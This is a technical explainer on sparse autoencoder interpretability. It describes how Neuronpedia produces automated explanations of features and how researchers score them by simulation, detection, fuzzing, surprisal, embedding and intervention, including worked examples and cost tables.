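- **For a broad concept**, 16k or 65k is a better starting point, especially with SAEs that don't use Matryoshka training, such as those in the first Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. In Gemma Scope 2, the early features of a wide SAE may do the same job.
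- **For detecting or removing a concept**, it is safer to use a group of related features than a single one, since splitting and absorption may have spread the concept across several. It is also worth testing the group on ordinary examples of the concept, not just on the text that activates it most strongly.
- **For browsing explanations**, a medium L0 is usually a better choice than a small one, because each feature then has more text to base an explanation on.

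Google DeepMind recommends a width of 262k with medium L0 as the default for Gemma 3, which is consistent with this evidence. The target L0 of 50 is at the low end of the range that Karvonen and colleagues suggest, and the Matryoshka training should limit absorption. For a claim about how the model works, rather than a quick search, it is worth checking whether a similar feature appears at another width or in another training run.

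Benchmark scores are not much help in choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each and compared them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics showed differences between the variants clearly greater than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each starting point. Someone deciding between widths of 65k and 262k will probably learn more by trying both on a few examples from their own task.

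## How does Neuronpedia produce a written explanation of a feature?

The easiest way to start exploring any SAE is usually to read the explanations of its features on Neuronpedia. To produce an explanation, Neuronpedia runs a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, keeps the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and asks another language model (the explainer) what they have in common. In the newer methods, the explainer reads only about 240 tokens of text per feature. The explanation depends heavily on which tokens those are and how the prompt arranges them.

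### From a neuron game to an archive of features

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes one of the site's first experiments, a role-playing game in which players explained neurons. A language model scored each explanation, and Lin hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

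The game served only one research question, so Lin closed it in early 2024 and made Neuronpedia a general host for interpretability data. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes early automatic explanations of SAE features written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Since March 2024 the site has also had an API that lets other programs use its data and tools.

Neuronpedia's code has been open source since March 31, 2025, so a research group can run its own copy, public or private, with its own SAEs. At that point the public site had data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and similar units, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. By late 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately, and more than five terabytes of data. Neuronpedia still advertises a search over 50 million features on its home page, but that number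 is probably out of date, because the Gemma 3 models alone have more than 64 million.

Anyone can download the explanations, feature pages and activations in bulk. This is better for a study of many features than using the API, which limits how many requests each user can make. In June 2025, Lin offered a higher limit for free to researchers who asked (*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025).

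The site has also expanded beyond SAE features. In June 2026, Neuronpedia announced a tool for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models. Some researchers are still interested in neurons, the site's original subject, although much of the field has turned to learned features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) reported that MLP neurons are sparse and that concise descriptions can fit them.

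### How text becomes a feature page

Neuronpedia starts with a corpus of text. For the 16k-wide SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens, from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The model computes a layer 5 activation for every token, the SAE turns each activation into feature values, and Neuronpedia records where each feature is active and how strongly. For one of the Llama Scope SAEs, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages from SlimPajama, which He and colleagues also used to train the SAE.

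Neuronpedia then keeps the passages with each feature's highest values. For example, feature 2026 of the layer 5 SAE has the explanation "sequences of tabs". Its activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.008%, or about 380 tokens in the sample. That is plenty for a set of examples unless most of them come from the same few documents.

The top logits don't require any text. In its last step, a language model compares the final residual-stream vector with a vector u_t for each token t in its vocabulary. The dot product is that token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. Neuronpedia does the same calculation with the feature's decoder direction d:

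effect on token t = u_t · d

The Korean feature in the first section's toy example has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a Korean syllable has the vector (1, 2), the feature's effect on it is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If the word "the" has the vector (1, −1), the effect is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The feature therefore makes the syllable more likely and "the" slightly less likely. Neuronpedia shows the ten tokens with the most positive effects and the ten with the most negative.

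This calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it can be uninformative for features in early layers. The positive list for the tab feature at layer 5 contains nothing obviously related to tabs, but it does include "Majefty", apparently a scanning error for "Majesty" in old books. Layer 25 is the last in Gemma 2 2B, so no later layers can change a feature's effect. One transcoder feature at that layer has a list of only number words, such as "Eight", "Nine" and "Fourteen".

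The feature page shows the explanation, the top-activating examples, both lists of logits, the density, and the most similar features by cosine similarity. A configuration panel gives the SAE's full path, the corpus, and the number of passages. Visitors can quickly check an explanation by typing in their own text to see whether the feature is active on it.

Neuronpedia has two kinds of search. The first compares the meaning of a query with the explanations, so it can find a feature only if the feature's explanation is reasonably good. The second runs the user's text through the model and lists the features that are most active on it. Researchers who can write a few examples of a concept should probably try the second search too, because it can find features with poor explanations.

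### What each method shows the explainer

At least five methods have produced explanations for the site. They differ mainly in what the explainer reads.

Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is the oldest of the five. It uses the prompts from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations of neurons. The explainer receives a sequence of tokens with their activations and writes a short description of what activates the neuron (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). The prompt puts each token next to its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. Lin adapted the code to newer explainers, and the method works the same way for SAE features as for neurons.

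The explanations tend to be long. One for a feature of the original Gemma 2B reads "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses". Lin points out that chat models learn to answer in full sentences, so their explanations are slow to read and take up space in crowded diagrams. The method also leaves out the top logits, even when they make the feature's role obvious.

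In May 2025, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* added the top logits and told the explainer to leave out phrases such as "phrases related to". The explanations were shorter but not always helpful. Of 20 that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for features at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, five amounted to "unclear" or "random". "Unclear" is more helpful to users than a confident guess, because it encourages them to read the examples.

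Neuronpedia made a larger change in June 2025 with *np_max-act-logits*, an attempt to reproduce the method Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to a model's output. The explainer gets a 24-token excerpt around each peak (the token where the feature is most active) instead of a value for every token. It also gets the peak token, the top ten logits and a list of the tokens that come right after the peaks.

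Lin added that last list because many features have more to do with the next token than with the current one. The prompt includes an instruction to write "say" followed by the pattern if the following tokens have one. It also includes examples of concise answers and of padding to avoid.

Two of Lin's examples show the effects of using the logits and asking for brevity. The older method explained one layer 21 transcoder feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The feature's top logits are all cities, and the new explanation is "cities". For another feature in the same layer, the old explanation was 23 words long and the new one is "sounds".

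Neuronpedia also has a simpler version, *np_max-act*, that doesn't use logits. Many of its recent explanations are for Arditi's SAEs for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, where three features, at layers 19, 23 and 27, are all explained as "cute". The method does less well on a very general feature. For feature 1 of a 16k-wide Gemma 3 27B SAE, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only "common words or tokens". The SAE's Matryoshka training puts frequent features near the start of the list, so this one may be active on too many kinds of text for a short phrase to describe.

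Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* is for explainers at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Flash. It has fewer instructions and examples, on the assumption that a stronger model can find the pattern without them. Recent explanations of features in a transcoder for the Gemma 3 27B chat model include "browser developer tools", "legal representation" and "garnishes or decorations".

| Method | Text shown to the explainer | Other information shown | Explainers in recent examples |
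|---|---|---|---|
| *oai_token-act-pair* | top passages, with a value for every token | none | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo |
| *np_token-act-pair-logits* | top passages, with a value for every token | top logits | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| *np_max-act-logits* | 24 tokens around each peak | peak tokens, next tokens, top 10 logits | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and others |
| *np_max-act* | 24 tokens around each peak | peak tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash and others |
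| *np_acts-logits-general* | 24 tokens around each peak | peak tokens, next tokens, top 10 logits | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

The short excerpts may cause *np_max-act-logits* to miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts. Lin warned of this when he announced the method, although he had not found an example. Twenty-four tokens is usually fewer than 20 English words, so a feature that depends on the topic of an earlier paragraph could look like a feature for the ordinary word on which it activates most strongly.

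### How "citation numbers" became "say 8"

Lin's main example is feature 14110 of the layer 20 transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia stores three explanations of it:

| Method | Explainer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *oai_token-act-pair* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "bracketed citation numbers within texts" |
| *oai_token-act-pair* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "citation numbers and reference identifiers in academic papers." |
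| *np_max-act-logits* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "say number 8" |

An invented passage shows where the older prompt goes wrong. Suppose the text is "earlier work (8) found" and the feature is active only on the opening parenthesis. The explainer receives something like this:

```
earlier   0
work      0
(        10
8         0
)         0
found     0
```

Several more passages like this would show a feature that is active on opening parentheses in academic text. The number after each parenthesis has a value of 0, which suggests that the number doesn't matter. "Citation numbers" is then a sensible description of where the feature is active, but it leaves out that the number is always the same.

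The newer prompt lists the tokens at the peaks separately from the tokens that follow them. In this example, the first list contains only parentheses and the second contains only 8s. Lin reports that every token after a peak of the real feature was "8", so the pattern was easy to see once those tokens had their own list.

The explanation "say 8" doesn't draw on the top logits, which begin with "Efq", "RenderAtEndOf" and "itſelf" and have nothing to do with the number 8. Five more layers come after layer 20, so the feature may raise the probability of "8" only indirectly, through later features. It may also not raise it at all. The explanation describes an effect on the output, but the only evidence for it is that an 8 came next in the top examples. A direct test would be to change the feature's value and see how the probability of "8" changes, if at all.

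In this comparison, the prompt mattered more than the explainer for this feature. The stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash with the older prompt, and Gemini found the pattern with the new one. Changing the prompt also worked for feature 13971 in the same transcoder. Neuronpedia has both the older explanation, "research citations or references to figures and tables", and the newer one, "say 'number 1'".

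Even with a better prompt, different explainer models can give different explanations of the same feature. For feature 4278 of the layer 25 transcoder, Neuronpedia shows two explanations from the new method: "Citations and numbers" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "say '8'" from GPT-5 mini. Explainers can also disagree about much simpler features. For feature 1 of an SAE at layer 0, two of the recent examples for *np_max-act-logits* show text about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the explanation "con", which describes part of the word "non-consecutively", while GPT-4.1 nano gave "science/tech", which describes the surrounding passage.

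### From the reply to the stored explanation

Neuronpedia cleans up the explainer's reply and stores it with the names of the method, the explainer and the account that requested it. An automatic account called @bot requested many of the explanations, but users can request new ones from a feature's page, so some features have several. When these disagree, the method name can help a reader judge them. For example, if one comes from *oai_token-act-pair* and the feature is in a late layer, it is worth checking which tokens follow the peaks.

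The clean-up sometimes fails, and the failures reveal how the prompt works. In one case, Neuronpedia stored the explainer's entire reasoning. It includes ten peak tokens, the tokens after them and the passages they came from. Four of them were:

| Peak token | Next token | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | of | "The Importance of Being Earnest" |
| Kill | a | "To Kill a Mockingbird" |
| Brief | History | "A Brief History of Time" |
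| Met | Your | "How I Met Your Mother" |

The explainer first identified the passages as titles of famous works. It then generated and discarded several wordings, including "title beginnings and following words", and tried to account for the top logits, which included "of" but also "Sincerely" and some foreign words. Its last line is "famous titles and their continuation". This description is fair, although the reasoning repeatedly misidentifies the four peak tokens as the first words of the titles.

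Ten excerpts of 24 tokens each make 240 tokens. For a feature of the Gemma 3 27B chat model, those 240 tokens represent a corpus of about 122 million tokens.

Another stored reply, for feature 262094 of a layer 5 transcoder for the same model, ends without an answer. The feature's ten peak tokens include "locked" four times, "time" twice, "Lookout" and "DIAG". The explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, goes through the lists repeatedly, and the text breaks off after "Let's reconsider", probably because it reached a length limit. If so, Neuronpedia saved the unfinished reasoning as the explanation.

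The reasoning in this reply also repeats the prompt's rules. An explanation should have 3 to 20 words, name a pattern instead of listing tokens, and avoid openings such as "this neuron detects" and "words related to". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite doesn't always follow these rules. It explained one feature as "M" and another as "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", when "words starting with Shak" would have been shorter and more accurate.

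Stronger explainers can leave similar traces. OpenAI's o3 explained a GPT-2 feature with a numbered remark that the top logits were mostly photography terms, followed by an arrow and the answer, "photo captions". A person can easily pick out the answer, but a program reading thousands of explanations from a bulk download may not. It therefore makes sense to filter out unusually long explanations and any that mention the names of the prompt's lists.

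### Which Gemma explanations are newer

In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced or added Gemma Scope explanations using a "General Explainer" designed for models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The General Explainer is probably the same method as *np_acts-logits-general*.

| Gemma 2 model | Widths | Layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 16k, 65k | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | replaced |
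| 9B base | 16k, 131k | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 | replaced |
| 9B chat | 16k, 131k | 9, 20, 31 | replaced |
| 27B base | 131k | 10, 22, 34 | new |

These SAEs have about 2 million of the more than 30 million features in the main release. For the 2B and 9B base models, the update covers only alternate layers in part of the second half. Explanations at layers 20 and 21 of the 2B model may therefore differ in style because of the method rather than the features. The table also has no attention or MLP SAEs.

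In a separate update in June 2025, Lin ran *np_max-act-logits* on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders and made its explanations the default in attribution graphs. Prioritizing late layers makes sense for both updates, because features there are closer to the output and their top logits are more informative.

### The strongest examples or a wider sample?

All five methods rely on the text where a feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling examples across the whole range of activation values. Explanations from the top examples alone were specific and described strong activations well, but they missed much of what the feature does at lower values. Wider sampling covered more of the range but sometimes made explanations too broad to be useful.

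Suppose a feature's activation is near 10 just before an 8, near 5 before other digits, and near 1 throughout any text with a lot of numbers. An explainer given only the top examples will produce "say 8". Given equal numbers of examples from each level, it may produce "numbers in technical text", which fits more of the activations but omits the feature's most distinctive property, its strong activation before an 8.

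The real "say 8" feature may have a similar problem. Its density is 4.6%, so it activates on about 145,000 tokens in a sample of 3.1 million, far too many for all of them to come just before an 8. The explanation can be correct for the strongest activations and still be wrong for most of the others. Feature 4278, which GPT-5 mini also explained as "say '8'", has a density of 23%. Gemini's vaguer "Citations and numbers" might describe its weaker activations better.

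Density is therefore worth checking before relying on an explanation. Ten top examples are a reasonable share of a feature's activations if it is active on a few hundred tokens in the sample, but a tiny and unusual selection if it is active on 100,000 or more.

The better approach also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone looking for a feature with a clear theme mostly needs to know about its strongest activations. Someone who wants to use the feature as a detector needs to know what else activates it, especially if the detector counts weak activations. Neuronpedia's explanations suit the first purpose better. For the second, a researcher should read examples at several activation levels or write a new explanation from a wider sample.

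### What a million explanations cost

Explaining millions of features is affordable if the model that writes the explanations is cheap. EleutherAI estimated the cost of processing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its own pipeline, using either Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared it with the cost of earlier methods. The table gives these costs per million features and applies the same rates to the 64 million Gemma 3 features on Neuronpedia.

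| Pipeline | 1.5 million features | Per million features | 64 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's, with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | about $870 | about $55,000 |
| EleutherAI's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | about $5,700 | about $360,000 |
| earlier methods | about $200,000 | about $130,000 | about $8.5 million |

EleutherAI's pipeline also scores explanations, so the cost of writing them may be lower than these totals. Prices have changed since 2024, when both explainers were new. In these totals, Claude cost more than six times as much as Llama 3.1. EleutherAI found that open models wrote reasonably good explanations, though somewhat worse than Claude's.

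At these rates, redoing all 30 million features in the first Gemma Scope would cost about $26,000 with Llama 3.1 and $170,000 with Claude. That may partly explain why Neuronpedia replaced only some of the explanations, and why so many of them come from small models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Explainers that reason first also write far more text per feature, and commercial APIs generally charge for all of it. In the famous titles example, the explainer wrote hundreds of words to reach a five-word answer.

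Cost hardly matters for a study of one behavior, since explaining 1,000 features costs less than $6 even at the Claude rate. A researcher who has narrowed a search to a few hundred candidate features can afford to explain them again with a stronger model, more examples and longer excerpts.

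## How are explanations scored?

Researchers score an explanation by giving it to a second language model, the scorer, and testing whether it helps the scorer predict where the feature is active in text that the explainer hasn't seen. In the oldest method, the scorer gives a number for every token, while in most newer methods it gives a yes or no for each passage. The yes-or-no approach takes far less computation, so it is practical to include many passages where the feature is inactive.

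Those passages matter because an explanation can be too broad as well as too narrow. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers nearly all the text that activates the feature, but low precision because it also covers a lot of text that doesn't. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall.

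### Simulation scoring

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in its 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage, then predicts how active the neuron or feature is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. In OpenAI's code, *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, each prediction is the average of the scorer's possible answers, weighted by probability. If the scorer assigns 10% to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the simulated activation is 1.1.

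The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations s and the true activations a:

r = Σ (s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √( Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (a_i − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages, and the sums run over every token in all the passages together. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Doubling every simulated value doesn't change the score, so the simulated values only have to match the pattern of the real activations.

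The invented passage from the previous section, "earlier work (8) found", has six tokens, and the feature is active only on the opening parenthesis. Three explanations would score as follows on this passage:

| Explanation | Scorer's prediction | r |
|---|---|---|
| "opening parentheses in citations" | 10 on "(" | 1 |
| "parentheses in citations" | 5 on "(" and 5 on ")" | 0.63 |
| "citation numbers" | 10 on "8" | −0.2 |

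Correlation was itself a substitute for ablation scoring, which takes more compute. Ablation scoring replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's behavior changes. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring and that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI found that even GPT-4's were worse than human-written ones.

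Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. One version makes these predictions one at a time. Another uses less compute by making them all at once, but it needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide.

Because of the cost, researchers have tended to use only a few passages per feature, usually a mix of the strongest examples and random ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that this gives too much weight to strong activations. This sampling also favors broad explanations. A scorer given the explanation "the word 'stop'" can mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation, because the sample probably contains few cases where the word appears and the feature is inactive.

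### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact values is mostly unnecessary. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it is active at all. They therefore treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. Their main tests evaluate each explanation on 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't.

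In **detection**, the scorer reads the explanation and five shuffled passages, and labels each one 1 or 0. It doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature, so an explanation can score highly even if it describes the right kind of text but the wrong word in it.

The task can also be ambiguous. In the prompt's sample answers for an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", a passage about tackles and a guard counts as a match, but one about a defensive end doesn't.

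In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. The marks are on the active tokens in passages that activate the feature, and on random tokens in the others. Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, but it can miss an error about the context in which they activate the feature.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing and only 0.43 on detection. Its explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". In fuzzing, the word "is" was marked, and the scorer correctly accepted it as such a verb. In detection, which has no marks, the explanation helped little because many sentences contain a linking verb and the feature is active on only some of them.

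EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing, from July 2024, was harder. It put the wrong marks on inactive tokens in passages that did activate the feature, so the scorer couldn't reject a passage just because its subject didn't match the explanation. EleutherAI reported that the scorer "utterly fails" to recognize the wrongly marked passages. Fuzzing scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Balanced accuracy

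Both tests need a measure that doesn't reward the scorer for always giving the same answer. Balanced accuracy averages the score on the two kinds of passage:

balanced accuracy = ½ (TP / P + TN / N)

P is the number of activating passages, and TP is how many of them the scorer accepts. N is the number of non-activating passages, and TN is how many of them it rejects.

Suppose a test has 20 activating snippets and 5 non-activating ones. A scorer that correctly labels 16 of the activating snippets and 4 of the non-activating ones has a balanced accuracy of ½ (0.80 + 0.80) = 0.80. A scorer that labels every snippet as activating, whatever the explanation, has a balanced accuracy of ½ (1.00 + 0.00) = 0.50.

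| Scorer | Correct on activating | Correct on non-activating | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses the explanation | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| always says "yes" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Raw accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two. Raw and balanced accuracy are the same when there are 100 passages of each kind, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests.

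A balanced accuracy of 0.80 can go with very low precision on ordinary text. Suppose 100 passages out of 100,000 activate a feature, and the scorer classifies 80% of the activating passages and 80% of the rest correctly. It predicts activation for 80 of the 100 activating passages, but also for 19,980 of the other 99,900. Only about 0.4% of the passages it picks out activate the feature. Anyone using an explanation to search a large corpus needs to know the false positive rate as well as the score.

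### Surprisal and embedding scoring

The next two methods give each passage a number, with no question for the scorer to answer, and check whether activating passages get higher numbers than the rest. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two activating passages get 3 and 1, and two non-activating passages get 2 and 0, the activating passage is higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

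**Surprisal scoring** measures how much an explanation helps a base model predict the passage itself. For a passage x and an explanation z, the number is:

V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

Here z₀ is a fixed, uninformative description, "Various unrelated sentences". An explanation such as "text about banks" should make a passage about a bank's branches easier to predict and help less with a passage about cooking. The method depends on how well the base model adjusts its predictions to a description. It probably works poorly for features that respond to punctuation or common words, because knowing that a passage contains a comma barely helps predict the other words.

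**Embedding scoring** treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the method rates each passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the explanation's. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better. The method works best when an explanation shares a topic with the activating text.

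Embedding scoring can fail when the explanation is about grammar. For example, a feature at layer 24 is active on words such as "plus", and its explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions. The explanation scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. It scored only 0.43 on embedding, because that sentence has little in common with a description of conjunctions.

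### Intervention scoring

The four newer methods so far, like simulation, test whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active. None tests what the feature does to the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident of OpenAI's GPT-4 explanations had high error rates and little causal effect. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test explanations of a feature's effects directly. It has four steps:

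1. Collect 40 prompts on which the feature is active, and cut each one off at the first token that activates it.
2. Add the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations on 10 of the prompts. Show an explainer which next tokens become more likely, and ask for a short description of what the feature promotes.
3. Have the model continue each of the other 30 prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature's direction added. Each continuation is at most eight tokens long.
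4. Show each continuation to a scorer, and measure how likely the scorer thinks it is that the description fits.

The score is the average gain in the log probability of the description z:

S = average of [ log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

If the scorer gives "fruits and vegetables" a probability of 1% after the changed text and 0.1% after the normal text, the gain is ln 10, or about 2.3.

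A strong enough intervention on a feature can make the model repeat the same few words, which would be easy to describe but uninformative. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each feature until the model's predictions have changed by a set amount, measured by KL divergence. Scores can be compared only if they were measured at the same KL divergence.

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than features from a random SAE, and they scored higher with their own descriptions than with shuffled ones. Intervention and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation, so some features that are hard to explain by the text that activates them are easier to explain by their effects. One feature at this layer makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. An ordinary explanation of this feature scored only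 0.6 on detection.

Scores were low in early layers, where a feature's effect on the output is less direct. A high score also doesn't show when the feature is active, so a researcher who wants to use the feature as a detector still needs one of the other tests.

### How far do the methods agree?

Paulo and colleagues applied five of the methods to the same 800 explanations of features from a 131k-wide Gemma 2 9B SAE. For 81 features, people also rated how well each explanation fitted at least five passages, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values.

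| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | – | 0.79 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | – |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, and their scores agree well. Embedding and surprisal score whole passages, and their results agree well with each other but not with simulation. Detection correlates fairly strongly with both fuzzing and embedding.

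Fuzzing scores match human ratings best, which supports using fuzzing in place of simulation. However, the rating scale seems designed for passages that activate the feature. If the raters saw only those passages, they would not have marked down an explanation for being too broad.

Even fuzzing and simulation can disagree sharply. An explanation about URLs with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the marks were either on part of a link or, probably, on text outside any link, so the scorer could easily tell the two cases apart. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of each URL activated the feature, and the explanation didn't include that information.

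For these reasons, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that an explanation names the right tokens but is vague about the context.

### What scoring costs

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring each feature on 100 passages.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
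|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring is cheaper still, at about $50 per 100,000 features. Paulo and colleagues suggest using it as a first pass to find explanations that need more work.

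Even the cheaper tests usually cost more than writing the explanations. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline could explain a million features for $200. Scoring that many by detection with Llama would cost about $5,900, although using fewer passages would reduce this. Scoring a few hundred randomly chosen features is usually enough to estimate an SAE's average, but it leaves most individual explanations without a score.

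### Scores for different autoencoders, explainers and scorers

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer in their main comparison of SAEs. These are the median scores:

| Units explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE, 262k wide | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE, 262k wide | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual-stream SAE, 131k wide | 0.76 | 0.74 |
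| Gemma 2 9B, residual-stream SAE, 16k wide | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations of SAE features score clearly higher than explanations of neurons here, but they are far from perfect. A median score of 0.76 on a balanced test means the scorer is wrong about a quarter of the time on a typical feature, and a quarter of the features in the 131k-wide SAE scored below 0.67 on fuzzing.

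The gap in scores between the Gemma and Llama SAEs is harder to interpret because the language models, training data and layers also differ. The first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored lower than later ones.

Scores depended less on which explainer was used than on whether it explained features or neurons. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 on fuzzing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human who explained 100 features both scored 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70. The human scored highest on simulation, at 0.36, and Claude scored 0.30. Asking Llama 70B to reason step by step did not significantly improve its explanations. Paulo and colleagues developed their prompt with Llama, so Claude might have done better with a prompt designed for it.

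Scores can also help a researcher choose between explanations of the same feature. For one feature, an explainer that saw only the top examples described "the concept of a buffer". When given a wider sample, the explainer also included cushions, other kinds of separation, and words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explanation from the top examples scored 0.89, while the one from the wider sample was a vague description of prepositions and articles and scored 0.54.

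The scorer affects the result too. For the same explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer and 0.76 with either Llama 70B or Claude. A low score can therefore come from a weak scorer, a poor explanation or a feature with no simple meaning. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) argues that this makes it hard to measure how interpretable the features themselves are with explanation scores. Comparisons between SAEs are more informative when the explainer, scorer, prompts and passages are the same.

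### Which scorers do Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope 2 use?

For its first scorer, Neuronpedia used OpenAI's simulation code, with a GPT model as the scorer and 20 texts for each explanation.

Newer scorers on the site, including fuzzing, come from Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for explaining and scoring features, formerly called `sae-auto-interp`. Fuzzing uses the same mix of passages as Paulo and colleagues' main tests, according to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, and the score is the balanced accuracy. The scorer runs at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its answers partly random, so the same explanation may get a slightly different score each time.

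The site's code also supports EleutherAI's embedding scorer, which needs an Nvidia graphics card. Neuronpedia directs researchers to use EleutherAI's Delphi directly for scoring large numbers of explanations. Delphi's documentation lists these scoring methods: detection (called `RecallScorer` in the code), fuzzing, simulation, surprisal and embedding. The simulation scorer is a modified copy of OpenAI's.

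Delphi can also make the test harder by choosing non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". With random passages, the explanation "the word 'stop'" may score almost as well as the more precise one, because few random passages contain "stop". Similar passages are more likely to contain the word in other contexts, where the broader explanation would wrongly predict activation. Random passages can also contain cues that make the right answer easy to guess without the explanation.

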